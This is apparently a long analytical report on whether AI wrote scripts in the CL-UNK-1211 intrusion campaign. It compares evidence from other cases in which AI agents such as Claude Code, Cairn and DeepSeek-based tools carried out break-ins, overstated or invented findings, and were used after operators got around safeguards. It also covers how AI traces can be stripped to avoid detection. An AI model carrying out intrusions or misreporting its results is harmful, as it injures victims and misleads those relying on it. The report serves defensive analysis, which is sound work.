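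The Hacker News does not quote any of the notes, but an invented example shows the kind of difference Unit 42 seems to mean. In a script that counts mail, a programmer might write "count msgs per folder". A chatbot might write "Now that we have the list of folders, let's count the messages in each one so you can see which mailboxes are busiest." The longer comment does not help a programmer who can read the code, but it makes sense in a reply to someone who asked for the script.

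Unit 42's argument relies on its reading of the notes as addressed to the person who asked for the code, and on the assumption that language models often write such notes and programmers seldom do. The assumption is plausible because companies train chatbots to answer people, and a chatbot's answer to a request for code usually mixes code with explanation. If the model puts some of the explanation in comments, anyone who copies the code copies that explanation too. Models also tend to work through problems in writing, which could account for the step-by-step reasoning.

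An intruder has reason to keep comments short, because they help whoever finds the file understand it. The people behind CL-UNK-1211 tried to wipe logs and ran reverse shells in memory, so it is strange that they left explanations on their victims' disks. Careless use of AI would explain this, since someone who did not write the comments may never have read them. PHP comments also do not reach the browser, so an operator who used the scripts only through web pages would not have seen them.

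### Other ways such notes could arise

People also write long, friendly comments, mostly when they teach. Programming tutorials address the reader as "you" and explain every step, and language models have learned from many of them. A malware developer could write this way for a less experienced colleague. If the colleague had asked for the tool, the comments would also fit Unit 42's description.

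The exact wording of the notes could help show whether AI wrote them. A note such as "You can change this folder name" could come from a tutorial as easily as from a chatbot. An apology for a mistake in the previous version, or an offer to add another feature, would be much stronger evidence of a chatbot, because colleagues would normally say such things by email or in a chat program. Unit 42's mention of "initial instructions" may mean that some of the notes referred to a request, but outsiders can't check without the text.

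The intruders could also have copied the code. They used other people's open-source web shells, and a script copied from a beginner's guide would include the guide's explanations. Copying is more plausible for one script than for several, especially if they did jobs specific to this campaign. The mail-searching script, search_social.php, was probably too specialised to come from a guide, but The Hacker News does not say whether it had notes. An investigator could check for copying by searching the web for a distinctive sentence from the notes. A match would show where the script came from, but a failed search would prove little because the original page may no longer be online.

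Borrowed code may itself come from AI. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that hundreds of supposed exploits, broken and probably AI-made, appeared after security fixes for PHP came out on 21 October 2026. An intruder who downloads such a file may get notes that a chatbot wrote for someone else. AI would then have written the script, but the intruder might never have used AI.

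Deliberate deception seems the least likely explanation, although the intruders did plant false signs of a red team. Fake chatbot notes could hide a developer's habits or native language, which analysts use as clues to identity. But the easiest way to produce convincing chatbot notes is to ask a chatbot, and then AI has still helped with the script. Unlike the red-team signs, fake chatbot notes would also give an administrator no reason to leave a suspicious file alone.

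It is harder to rule out that a person wrote the code and a model only edited it. A developer might paste in a broken script, ask for a fix, and get it back with explanatory notes added. Those notes would look the same as the notes in a script that AI wrote from scratch. The term "AI-assisted" covers both cases, so this possibility mainly affects how much of the work to attribute to the model.

Traces of AI on a server may have nothing to do with the intruder. *Codex Red*, by the security company Huntress, describes a developer who used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build two applications and also to fight an infection on the same Linux machine. Codex dealt with symptoms such as the loud fan noise caused by a hidden cryptocurrency miner but did not fully remove the threat, and its commands made the incident harder for Huntress' analysts to assess. A ministry's web contractor could also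 have left AI-written PHP files on a server. This would not explain a script that steals passwords, but a script that counts messages could belong to an administrator. The Hacker News calls the suspect scripts malicious, so Unit 42 presumably had other reasons to connect them with the intruders.

### How much one sign can prove

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. To apply it to the notes, an analyst needs to know what share of such scripts AI writes in general, how often AI-written scripts contain such notes, and how often human-written scripts do:

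P(AI, given notes) = (share by AI × rate in AI scripts) ÷ (share by AI × rate in AI scripts + share by humans × rate in human scripts)

The numbers in this example are all invented, because the published account of CL-UNK-1211 doesn't give these figures. Suppose that investigators found 1,000 scripts on hacked servers, that AI wrote 30% of them, and that notes of this kind appear in 90% of the AI-written scripts and 5% of the human-written ones. Then 270 of the 300 AI-written scripts have notes, and so do 35 of the 700 human-written scripts. AI therefore wrote 270 of the 305 scripts with notes, or about 89%.

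Now suppose that 20% of the human-written scripts have such notes, perhaps because many of their authors copied from tutorials. Then 140 human-written scripts have notes, and AI wrote only 270 of the 410 scripts that have them, or about 66%. An analyst who attributed every script with notes to AI would be wrong about one time in three.

The rate among AI-written scripts matters less. If only half of them contained notes, and 5% of the human-written ones did, the probability that AI wrote these scripts would still be 81%. Studying human programmers would therefore be more useful than collecting more examples from chatbots. Old malware would make a good comparison. No chatbot helped to write the PHP scripts that intruders used in 2015, so any conversational notes in them came from people. Human habits may have changed since then, though, and programmers who read a lot of AI-written code may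 have started to imitate it.

The starting share matters just as much. A starting share of 10% instead of 30% would lower the original 89% to 67%. The right share for late 2025 is hard to know. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines more than 400 samples that involve AI in some way, including code that language models wrote and malware that imitates AI brands. But Unit 42 chose the samples for their connection with AI, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of all malware AI wrote.

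Unit 42 found notes in several scripts, but the scripts probably aren't independent evidence. A human author who liked to write in a tutorial style would do so in script after script, and someone who planted notes to mislead would probably plant them in more than one. With the first set of invented numbers, notes in two independent scripts would raise the probability from 89% to over 99%, so notes in related scripts would raise it by less. The repetition mostly makes it less likely that the intruders happened to copy one odd file.

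Unit 42 is probably right that AI wrote at least some of the scripts. Notes that answer a particular request should be rare in human-written code, and no other explanation accounts as easily for finding them in several scripts. The main uncertainty is whether the notes really do answer requests, which readers cannot judge from a description.

### Signs of AI in other malware

Other security companies have concluded from the style of malware that AI helped write it. The published accounts of their cases give no indication of how often people write in the same style, so ranking the signs is a matter of judgement. Conversational notes should rank highest because they can preserve part of a person's exchange with a model.

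Huntress had similar, fairly good evidence in a case from June 2026, in which an intruder ran a script on a company's Windows server to list users, computers and other parts of the network. Ankura (2026) summarises Huntress' reasons for thinking that a language model had given extensive help: needlessly elaborate fallback mechanisms, placeholder text, stylised output and an "iterative title". Placeholder text is meant to be replaced, so finding it suggests that the intruder hadn't finished adapting someone else's work, though that could have been a human's template. The iterative title presumably marked one version in a series, as if the intruder had kept asking for improvements, but people number their own drafts too. The two signs together are more convincing than either would be alone.

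Emoji are a weaker sign than conversational notes but still a useful one. In January 2026 the security company Zscaler detected a campaign against Iraqi government officials by a group that it calls Dust Specter and links to Iran. Its researchers decompiled two pieces of the group's malware, turning the finished programs back into approximate source code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian Cyber Threat Actor Targets Iraqi Government Officials in AI-Powered Campaign*, they found emoji and Unicode text, which they thought "strongly suggests" the use of generative AI. Unlike comments, emoji in a program's messages survive compilation because the program needs the messages when it runs.

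Palo Alto Networks' *Unmasking Boggy Serpens' AI-Powered Surge* makes the same argument about LampoRAT, whose logs used check marks and crosses to show whether an action had worked. It argues that human malware authors write terse status messages, whereas models produce such symbols when someone asks for a "user-friendly" script. Analysts who read malware every day may well be right, but this remains an impression until someone counts how often the symbols appear in human-written and AI-written malware. Web developers have put emoji in their tools' output for years, and some of those developers might also write malware.

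Zscaler's mention of Unicode text is much less persuasive. Unicode is the standard that lets computers represent nearly all the world's writing systems, so any program with a message in Arabic or Persian is likely to contain it. Infosecurity Magazine does not say what the text was. Decorative symbols would add a little to the evidence from the emoji, but ordinary Arabic words would add nothing.

Unit 42 also describes the way search_social.php displayed its results as "user-friendly". The wording is Unit 42's, and there is no evidence that it came from an intruder's request to a chatbot, so the shared phrase should not be treated as a link with LampoRAT.

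Numbered comments are even weaker evidence. The French security company HarfangLab found them in a campaign it named RedKitten, which targeted people who were documenting human rights abuses in Iran. The attackers used Excel spreadsheets containing a malicious macro, a small program inside an Office document. The Hacker News reports that HarfangLab cited the macro's overall style, its variable names and methods, and a comment that began with "PART 5" as signs of AI use. Language models often divide an answer into numbered parts, but so do people who write long programs, and many of them learned to do it at school. The quoted comment describes the next step without addressing anyone, so it lacks the feature that makes the CL-UNK-1211 notes distinctive. Other analysts can hardly test a judgment about "overall style" without a list of the features behind it.

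Taken individually, the signs in MiniFast are the weakest evidence of these. MiniFast is a Windows backdoor that the Iranian group Nimbus Manticore used in attacks between February and April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target US Aviation with Phishing and SEO Poisoning Campaign* reports that Check Point, the company that analysed it, noticed long and repetitive names, debugging-style status messages, and excessive error handling (code that runs when something goes wrong) around trivial functions. Large software companies often require a lot of error handling and long descriptive names, and developers of every kind forget to remove their test messages. The signs are better evidence in combination, and Check Point found them together in the backdoor and in the programs that load it.

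The better signs of AI authorship, such as comments and emoji, are also easier to remove. Anyone can strip the comments from a script automatically without changing what it does, or ask the model to leave them out. Replacing emoji takes a few minutes. Excessive error handling is a weaker sign, but rewriting it throughout a program takes more work, and some of it remains visible after compilation. An analyst who studies a carefully edited tool may therefore have only the weaker signs left.

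Editing would cause the same trouble for an automatic detector, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell human-written code from AI-written code. A detector that relied on comments could do very well on unedited chatbot answers but fail once someone deleted the comments. One trained on student exercises might also mistake unusual human-written malware for AI-written code. A useful test for the CL-UNK-1211 scripts would need to use PHP and shell scripts whose authors are known, including some edited scripts, and report how many human-written scripts the detector wrongly flagged. The test would also need repeating as models change, because a new model may write code differently from the models that produced the training examples.

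A script without notes may still come from AI. The intruders could have removed the notes from some files and missed others, or the model may have added notes to only some scripts. The scripts with notes therefore set a minimum for how much AI contributed to CL-UNK-1211.

### From a few scripts to the whole attack

Showing that AI wrote most of the intruders' tools would take much more evidence. People other than the intruders wrote the open-source web shells. The custom web shells may or may not have contained notes, and a compiled program like SysGoRAT keeps no comments. The Hacker News doesn't report how many scripts had notes or how many Unit 42 found in total, so "multiple" could mean most of the scripts or only a small share.

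The notes are even weaker evidence of whether an agent ran the attack. The Hacker News refers to language models "and/or" automated agents, which leaves open whether there were any agents.

Such a script can reach a server in a third way, besides the two that Unit 42 mentions. A coding assistant can save a finished file on the developer's own computer, and a person can then upload it through a web shell. The file may contain exactly the same notes, even though nobody copied anything out of a chatbot and no agent touched the victim's server.

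Unit 42 applied a stricter standard to a similar question in another investigation. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that Unit 42 found signs of Codex in the folders where an attacker developed exploits. It could not verify that the attacker had used Codex, because the chat logs had not survived. It did have logs showing a different agent at work in that case. By this standard, notes in a script are a reason to look for an agent, but not proof that one was used.

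Use of an ordinary chatbot would leave different evidence. When Unit 42 investigated attacks on Mexican organisations, it found that the attackers had installed NextChat, a program for chatting with language models, on their own infrastructure. This suggests that a person was asking a model for help, although it does not show which scripts were written that way. The Hacker News mentions nothing similar for CL-UNK-1211.

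The best comparison is Unit 42's study of 24 November 2026, in which Dekel and Fakterman describe the "distinct operational traces" that AI agents left in more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises these traces. In these campaigns, attackers planted a web shell and then handed the work to an agent, but people still chose the goals and made the strategic decisions. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* adds traces from a ransomware case in which the attacker told the company's negotiators about using AI agents. The table compares both sets of traces with the published account of CL-UNK-1211.

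| Trace of an agent | Source | Reported for CL-UNK-1211? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in scripts that explain the reasoning | Faisal | Yes |
| Overly descriptive comments | Faisal | Only the notes |
| Titled section headers among shell commands | Faisal | No |
| Very short gaps between commands | Faisal | No |
| Results in machine-readable formats | Faisal | No |
| Structured text files that pass information between agents | Unit 42 | No |
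| Python caches and paired asset folders | Unit 42 | No |

Some of these traces are weak evidence even when they appear. The intruders may have used Python, a programming language, somewhere, since Porat and Fakterman list it among their report's subject tags. But Python routinely creates cache folders to make programs start faster, whether a person or an agent wrote the programs, so a cache folder alone would not point to an agent.

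The gaps between commands are more informative. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of about one every ten seconds. Another campaign ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, an average of only about one every two minutes. An average over a whole campaign can hide short bursts of very fast work.

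Speed is convincing evidence of an AI agent when each command depends on the result of the one before. Speed alone does not prove that an agent was there, because an ordinary script can run hundreds of commands in a second. Faisal describes an agent that tried five different ways to gain administrator rights after earlier attempts had failed. When ready-made exploit programs did not work, it compiled its own on the victim's machine. A human expert could do this slowly, and a fixed script could quickly run through a prepared list, but a quick and sensible response to an unexpected error is much harder to explain without a language model.

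Strange mistakes can also be clues. According to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*, the security company Elastic saw signs of automation in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signs included repeated commands seconds apart and an exploit followed by a basic coding error. People also make basic errors after difficult work, so the timing is probably the better clue.

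The times of the commands in CL-UNK-1211 could therefore show a lot about how the intruders worked. Sensors on the servers may have recorded these times, at least until the intruders tried to switch off the security software, but The Hacker News doesn't report them.

Notes were common in the agents' scripts, although the summary is a little unclear about how common. Faisal writes that the agents embedded reasoning notes in every campaign, and then that these notes were visible in the scripts in more than half of the campaigns. Both figures may overstate how often agents in general leave notes. If Unit 42 used such notes to find some of the campaigns, it would have missed agents that left none.

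Chatbots also write such notes, so even knowing reliably how often agents leave them would not settle whether a person or an agent put the CL-UNK-1211 scripts on the servers. An investigator would also need to know how often the notes appear in scripts that people have copied from a chatbot, and Unit 42's November study is about agents. Copied scripts may contain fewer notes, because a person copying from a chat window normally takes the code block and leaves the surrounding explanation behind, while an agent can write a file and run it before anyone has looked at it.

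The mail-searching script is weak evidence against the use of an agent, because it displayed its results on a page that a person could read easily, whereas the agents in the November study reported in formats meant for other programs. But agents can write for people too, as in the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, where the attacker had an agent leave the victim an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. Some scripts in CL-UNK-1211 may also have arrived through a person and others through an agent.

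The notes may become less common in future attacks. TechRadar quotes Google's researchers as saying that agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", and reports that the researchers expect the attacks to become stealthier. Attackers could remove the notes and slow their agents to a human pace. Investigators would then find little on a victim's server to distinguish an agent from a person, and would depend more on records from the attackers' own machines.

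## Attackers' logs and laboratory tests: what AI has done in other intrusions

Investigators sometimes obtain attackers' own records, usually because someone left a server open to the public. AI companies also keep records of how customers use their models. Both kinds can show what a person asked a model to do, the model's output and the commands that followed. Using such records, investigators have established AI's part in several intrusions far more firmly than the published evidence allows for CL-UNK-1211.

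### An AI company's own logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025, a few weeks before Unit 42's observations of CL-UNK-1211 begin. The attackers used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands and write software. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

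A person began each attack by giving the attackers' framework a target. The framework split the work into small tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude, which searched for reachable services, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, and tried stolen passwords on other machines. At one technology company, Claude also queried databases and sorted the results by intelligence value. It kept structured notes so another session or operator could continue where it had stopped.

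People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords on further machines and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the operation's pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not publish the calculation. The share also depends on how work is measured. A model that sends thousands of probes does most of the work if every action counts equally, even if a person's single decision about which target to attack matters more.

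The evidence for an agent holds whatever the exact percentage. At its peak, the operation sustained several requests per second, faster than any person could type, and Anthropic could see its own model producing them.

Its logs also showed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Investigators who recover an agent's notes have to check them too, because a line recording a successful break-in may be wrong.

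Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude, not any work they did by hand or with another company's model. It thinks they passed some of their access on to other teams.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes most of the CL-UNK-1211 campaign. In most of these attacks, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they do not show how often intruders use agents.

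One of these attackers used methods similar to those in CL-UNK-1211. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist hid a web shell among a website's font files and added a WordPress plugin that collected the passwords people submitted. The CL-UNK-1211 intruders altered PHP login pages for much the same purpose. Anthropic had the activist's sessions with Claude, but an investigator with only the web shell and the plugin might not have guessed that AI was involved.

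The American cybersecurity agency CISA has concluded from incidents at US government bodies that agent frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The altered login pages and searched mailboxes in CL-UNK-1211 therefore fit a human intruder and an agent about equally well.

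### Servers that attackers left open

Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, began the research for *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) with the C2 servers of TencShell, the Rshell-based malware that Cato Networks had described. In June 2026 it searched for other servers that gave the same distinctive response and found 13 in all. One had a public folder with 2,431 files, including PHP web shells, exploit scripts, copied login pages, stolen data and hundreds of files of model output.

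The AI logs cover 8 to 12 June. They show Claude Code running commands and keeping sessions going, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek planned the attacks and wrote scripts. Together they reworked failed exploits and built fake login pages. Claude Code had an instruction file for creating, testing and improving the pages.

Claude Code can work with a model from another company, so an investigator who finds it on a server in another case cannot assume that Claude planned anything. Anthropic's logs might also contain little of an attack that used another company's model.

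The victims resemble those of CL-UNK-1211. The attackers took employees' names, positions and national identity numbers from a Thai government system. From an Afghan government application, they took source code, code for handling mail, and passwords to a database of citizens' complaints. Hunt.io found test entries in the Thai system, which it attributes to hands-on work, and inconsistent folder names, which suggest that several people worked separately.

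It is less clear what AI contributed to each break-in. Hunt.io describes how the attackers used the models across the campaign but does not match the logs to when they entered the Thai or Afghan system. The 980 files on the Thai system suggest a long intrusion, and the logs cover only five days, so the attackers may have started using the models after they had broken in. Hunt.io's summary of findings also lists government systems in Taiwan among those the attackers exploited, but its detailed account of Taiwan describes only companies, two of which the attackers broke into.

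Cisco Talos examined the open server of UAT-10147, a criminal group that manipulates search results and steals data. The server held a guide to attacking a type of Microsoft web server, several Python scripts and a log of findings, all of which Talos attributes to AI. The guide explains what the attacker needs beforehand, how to check that the attack has worked, and how to gain more rights afterwards. It also warns against one check that had proved useless, which suggests that the group and its tools had learned from failed attempts.

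One part of the guide records an attack on a real organisation, including its server names and addresses. The log contains more than 12 responses from a victim's server, which confirm that the attackers' commands ran there. These records connect the AI-written material with an actual intrusion. The scripts could install a trojan, plant a web shell, send data out and check where on a server the attackers could save files.

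The best evidence of AI taking part directly in an attack is the group's use of PentestGPT, a security-testing tool that uses a language model. Talos saw the group use it from a C2 server to scan websites and run exploits, one of which succeeded. The group had also installed DeepAudit, an AI tool that searches source code for flaws. Talos is highly confident that the group intended to use DeepAudit to find flaws it could exploit on victims' servers, but did not see the group exploit any such flaws.

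People still did part of the work. In some intrusions the group planted a web shell and then set up its malware manually. The number of victims that AI helped to attack is unknown.

Rapid7's *From a Single Alert to 1,000 Files* (2026) describes a server used for testing and delivering malware to Windows computers. The server held 1,048 files, according to The Hacker News, including bait documents, failed experiments and notes. Rapid7 bases much of its case that AI was used on the style of the notes and website code, the same sort of evidence as in CL-UNK-1211. It also found a file path that pointed to Coderrr, an open-source AI coding tool. The path is stronger evidence than the style, but it does not show what Coderrr wrote.

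The operator had taken a published trick for making Windows start the wrong program and prepared 59 files to try it on other programs. Each file had a written theory of why it might work and a place in the testing order. A model can produce a list like this in minutes. The notes describe the files as candidates, so 59 is not a count of working attacks.

The server's unusually complete delivery records show 77,098 requests from 3,892 internet addresses and 2,441 "launch events" over about five and a half days. A launch event means a computer requested or opened a malicious file from the server. Rapid7 cannot tell how many computers the malware infected.

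### Records of an agent framework

Cairn is an open-source framework that lets a language model carry out an intrusion. The model reviews what it has established so far, chooses one action and runs it, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model decides that it has met the goal, runs out of options or is told to stop. The records give investigators very strong evidence because they connect each action with the result before it.

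Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) analyses one set of attacks carried out with Cairn. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained unauthorised access or took data at 10 of them. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

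Unit 42 also identified the models. Thirteen operations ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the other twelve ran on two versions of DeepSeek V4. The published evidence on CL-UNK-1211 does not establish whether a model ran any part of that campaign.

The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. At an industrial standards body, the agents found dozens of working passwords and gained control of customers' meeting and voting functions, and the attackers overwrote a live ballot document. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. Claude often overstated its successes in the case Anthropic reported, so this figure needs checking against the union's own systems. Help Net Security does not report whether anyone checked it.

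Cairn had some help. One task against a supplier of semiconductor equipment came with remote-access addresses, group names and shared passwords for several sites, which someone must have collected earlier. Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team ran all 25 operations. It concludes that AI increased the number and range of attacks without making them more complex.

Amazon's security researchers obtained records of other attacks after finding a Cairn installation that required no login. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes how Cairn's AI agents attacked a university in East Asia in September. The agents spent about 16 hours trying to take over one database server and failed. They then gathered about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers and tried over 30,000 combinations of names and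 passwords for more than six hours, also without success.

Finally, the agents turned to a medical imaging application and found a previously unreported flaw. They went from studying its interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and gained root rights in a later session. The human operator stepped in for one session, giving the agents a route into a second university's network and directing them to other machines there.

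An investigator who examined only the medical server would have seen 11 minutes of very efficient activity and might have suspected an expert with a prepared exploit. The long record of failed attempts was in the attackers' own logs and on other machines. Unit 42's published evidence about CL-UNK-1211 likewise comes from what the intruders left on servers they had already entered.

An AI agent can control a victim's computer without any AI software on it. Help Net Security reports that in the attacks on educational institutions that Kaspersky investigated, the language model ran on the attackers' C2 server and sent commands to malware that contained no AI and only carried them out. People had first broken in by hand, looked around for about a day and left the network alone for two weeks. After they installed the malware, the agent used it to set up persistence and examine the machine within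 two minutes.

SysGoRAT could work in the same arrangement, because it carries out whatever commands its C2 server sends. Its lack of AI functions is therefore no evidence that a person was typing the commands.

Companies besides Unit 42 have measured how much faster agents issue commands than people do. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says a person at a keyboard usually issues at most 40 commands an hour. ARTEX, the agent framework used in the attacks that CrowdStrike described in October, could issue more than 1,500. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's researchers saw one ARTEX sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds.

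Good records of what an agent did can still leave its results uncertain. CrowdStrike had transcripts from the ARTEX campaign but confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine organisations. Its separate figure of about 140 compromised targets includes intrusions it considered likely with moderate confidence, so that figure is not a count of confirmed break-ins.

### AI tools whose role nobody could prove

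The October 2026 attacks on 24 firewalls and a management server look at first like another case of this kind. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that Dream recovered the attackers' logs, exploit tools, scripts and target lists. The attackers' tools included Claude Code and aiscan, a security program they had configured to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Tom's Guide adds that there were prompts in Chinese and that the scripts' consistent formatting and comments suggested help from AI.

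Dream nevertheless cautioned that it had no direct evidence that AI created the exploits or carried out the attacks. The AI programs could have been on the server without being used in the break-ins. This caution was sensible, even though Dream had far more of the attackers' files than Unit 42 has described for CL-UNK-1211.

The speed of the attacks can be explained without an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an automated program worked through 240 firewalls, five at a time, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It could therefore finish the list in at most 24 hours, which fits Dream's dates of 23 and 24 October. At 22 of the 24 firewalls it broke into, the attackers only planted a web shell. The other two belonged to a US government-affiliated organisation, where the attackers set up lasting access and went on to the management server.

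AI might have been more useful for preparing the firewall attacks. The attackers had obtained and decrypted the firewalls' software, mapped how nine versions of it used memory and tested their exploit in a laboratory. Anthropic saw another group use Claude for very similar work, from decrypting the software of network devices to testing exploits on copies of them. That makes AI assistance plausible here, but Dream has no comparable record of a model doing the work.

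Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, made the firewalls. Unit 42 confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October, so there is little doubt that the break-ins happened. The main uncertainty is what AI contributed.

Dream reached a much stronger conclusion about AI in an earlier case, where it had better evidence. Tom's Hardware describes the evidence in that case as an online archive of 1,395 files from a platform built on two open-source agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw. The files show that as many as eight agents worked in parallel for four days in July 2026. The agents mapped 21 systems of an Asian government, broke into at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one method failed, the platform assigned another agent to research an alternative. Dream could not identify which model the agents used.

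Even proof that an intruder used an agent does not prove that the agent caused the thefts, as Unit 42's investigation of the man who controlled a DeepSeek-based agent over Telegram shows. According to Unit 42, the agent accidentally exposed its working files by starting a file server in its home directory. The logs showed it choosing targets, downloading exploits and trying them without further instructions.

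None of the agent's attacks succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The same intruder also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. Without the logs, someone who found the agent and the stolen data on the same server would probably have attributed the thefts to the agent.

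In several of the cases described so far, the operators also got around safeguards that should have stopped the models from helping them.

### CL-UNK-1211 beside the other cases

The table lists the main cases by the records investigators had. "Nothing certain" means that AI may well have helped, but no published record shows that it did.

| Case | Records | What AI demonstrably did | What people did | What remains unknown |
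|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code espionage (Anthropic) | The provider's own logs | Found flaws, attacked, sorted stolen data | Chose targets, approved key steps | Any work outside Claude |
| Exposed folder (Hunt.io) | 2,431 files, with five days of AI logs | Ran commands, reworked exploits, built fake login pages | Some hands-on work in a Thai system | AI's part in each break-in |
| UAT-10147 (Cisco Talos) | Guide, scripts, findings log, installed tools | Scanned websites and ran exploits; wrote tools, in Talos' judgment | Set up some malware manually | How many victims AI helped to attack |
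| Phishing toolkit (Rapid7) | 1,048 files and delivery records | Nothing certain; probably wrote notes and tests | Ran the delivery campaign | AI's exact part; number of infections |
| Cairn operations (Unit 42) | The framework's records of each operation | Chose and carried out steps in 25 operations | Set goals, supplied some passwords | Whether victims confirmed the logged thefts |
| Firewall attacks (Dream, in Tom's Guide) | Attack logs, exploit tools, about 40 scripts | Nothing certain; may have written scripts | Unclear how much they did without AI | Whether the attackers used the AI tools |
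| CL-UNK-1211 | Malware and scripts | Nothing certain; probably wrote some scripts | Unclear | The model, the requests, and who or what ran the scripts |

As in the firewall attacks and the phishing toolkit, the case that AI was involved in CL-UNK-1211 depends mostly on how the attackers' files read. The evidence is better in one respect, because Unit 42 calls the scripts with the notes malicious and connects them with real intrusions, whereas an AI program on an attacker's server may never have been used in an attack. If AI wrote the scripts, it helped make tools that the intruders used.

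In most other respects, the evidence on CL-UNK-1211 is more limited. Dream had the attackers' logs and target lists, and Rapid7 had notes on failed experiments. The public account of CL-UNK-1211 includes none of these, and it has no prompts or record of how quickly the commands followed one another.

The intruders' own servers would be the most promising place to look for such records. Talos found UAT-10147's files by following a connection from a hacked computer, and Hunt.io started from known C2 servers. Unit 42 has a similar starting point in the address built into SysGoRAT. But an address leads to an attacker's files only if the attacker has left them exposed, or if a hosting company or the police obtain them.

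The well-documented cases are also a biased sample. Most became public because the attackers forgot a password or an agent opened a folder by mistake. A more careful group could use the same agents and leave investigators only the files on its victims' servers. The lack of agent logs for CL-UNK-1211 is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers didn't use an agent.

### Tests on simulated networks

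Laboratory tests can show whether the AI models available at the time could have run an intrusion like this. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break into them. Unlike investigators, the testers know where the model started and whether it reached the goal.

In April 2026, the last month of Unit 42's observations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened, and the testers had planted no weaknesses in it, so both models did original security research to get in. The median cost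 for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The December result does not show what AI could do during the CL-UNK-1211 campaign, which Unit 42 last observed more than seven months earlier. For most of the campaign, no model had passed the institute's test on even the small network. This makes it less likely that an agent ran the whole operation, from the first break-in to the theft of mail, without human help.

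The institute's test results do not make a supervised agent unlikely. Anthropic saw Claude break into a few real organisations in September 2025, seven months before any model passed the institute's easier test. Human operators approved Claude's steps and checked its claims. They also had it try about 30 targets, so the campaign could produce results even if Claude failed against most of them, whereas a model in a test has to get through one particular network.

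Other attackers were also using AI on a large scale while CL-UNK-1211 was active. The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026) describes an intruder who used Claude and DeepSeek in attacks that compromised more than 600 firewalls. The company Team Cymru linked the intruder to CyberStrikeAI, a platform that connects language models to more than 100 security tools. The platform is open source, so anyone could obtain it, and Team Cymru counted 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026.

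The known tasks in CL-UNK-1211 were also much easier than taking over a network. An agent that could not have taken over the institute's small network might still have been able to search settings files for passwords, count messages and write a PHP page to display the results. People could have planted the web shells first and then given the agent these tasks, much as the attackers in Kaspersky's case broke in by hand before installing their agent.

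The tests are easier than real attacks in other ways. In the December test, the models faced no active defenders, ran without their usual safeguards and had extra starting access because of a setup error. On a ministry's server, security software may block a command or an administrator may notice it. A model that succeeds in the laboratory could therefore fail on the server, and an intruder may not have access to the model the institute tested.

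Even a perfect test result for a model available in October 2025 would not show that the intruders used it, because a skilled person could carry out every step reported for CL-UNK-1211, and so could a less skilled person with scripts from a chatbot. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to give the same tasks on identical servers to AI agents, people with chatbots and people working alone, then compare the notes, timings and files each group left.

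## Who was responsible: the evidence and its gaps

Attribution is a judgment about who carried out an intrusion, made with a stated degree of confidence. The Hacker News does not attribute CL-UNK-1211 to any person, group or country. It gives only the label, which Unit 42 assigns under written rules.

### From a cluster to a named actor

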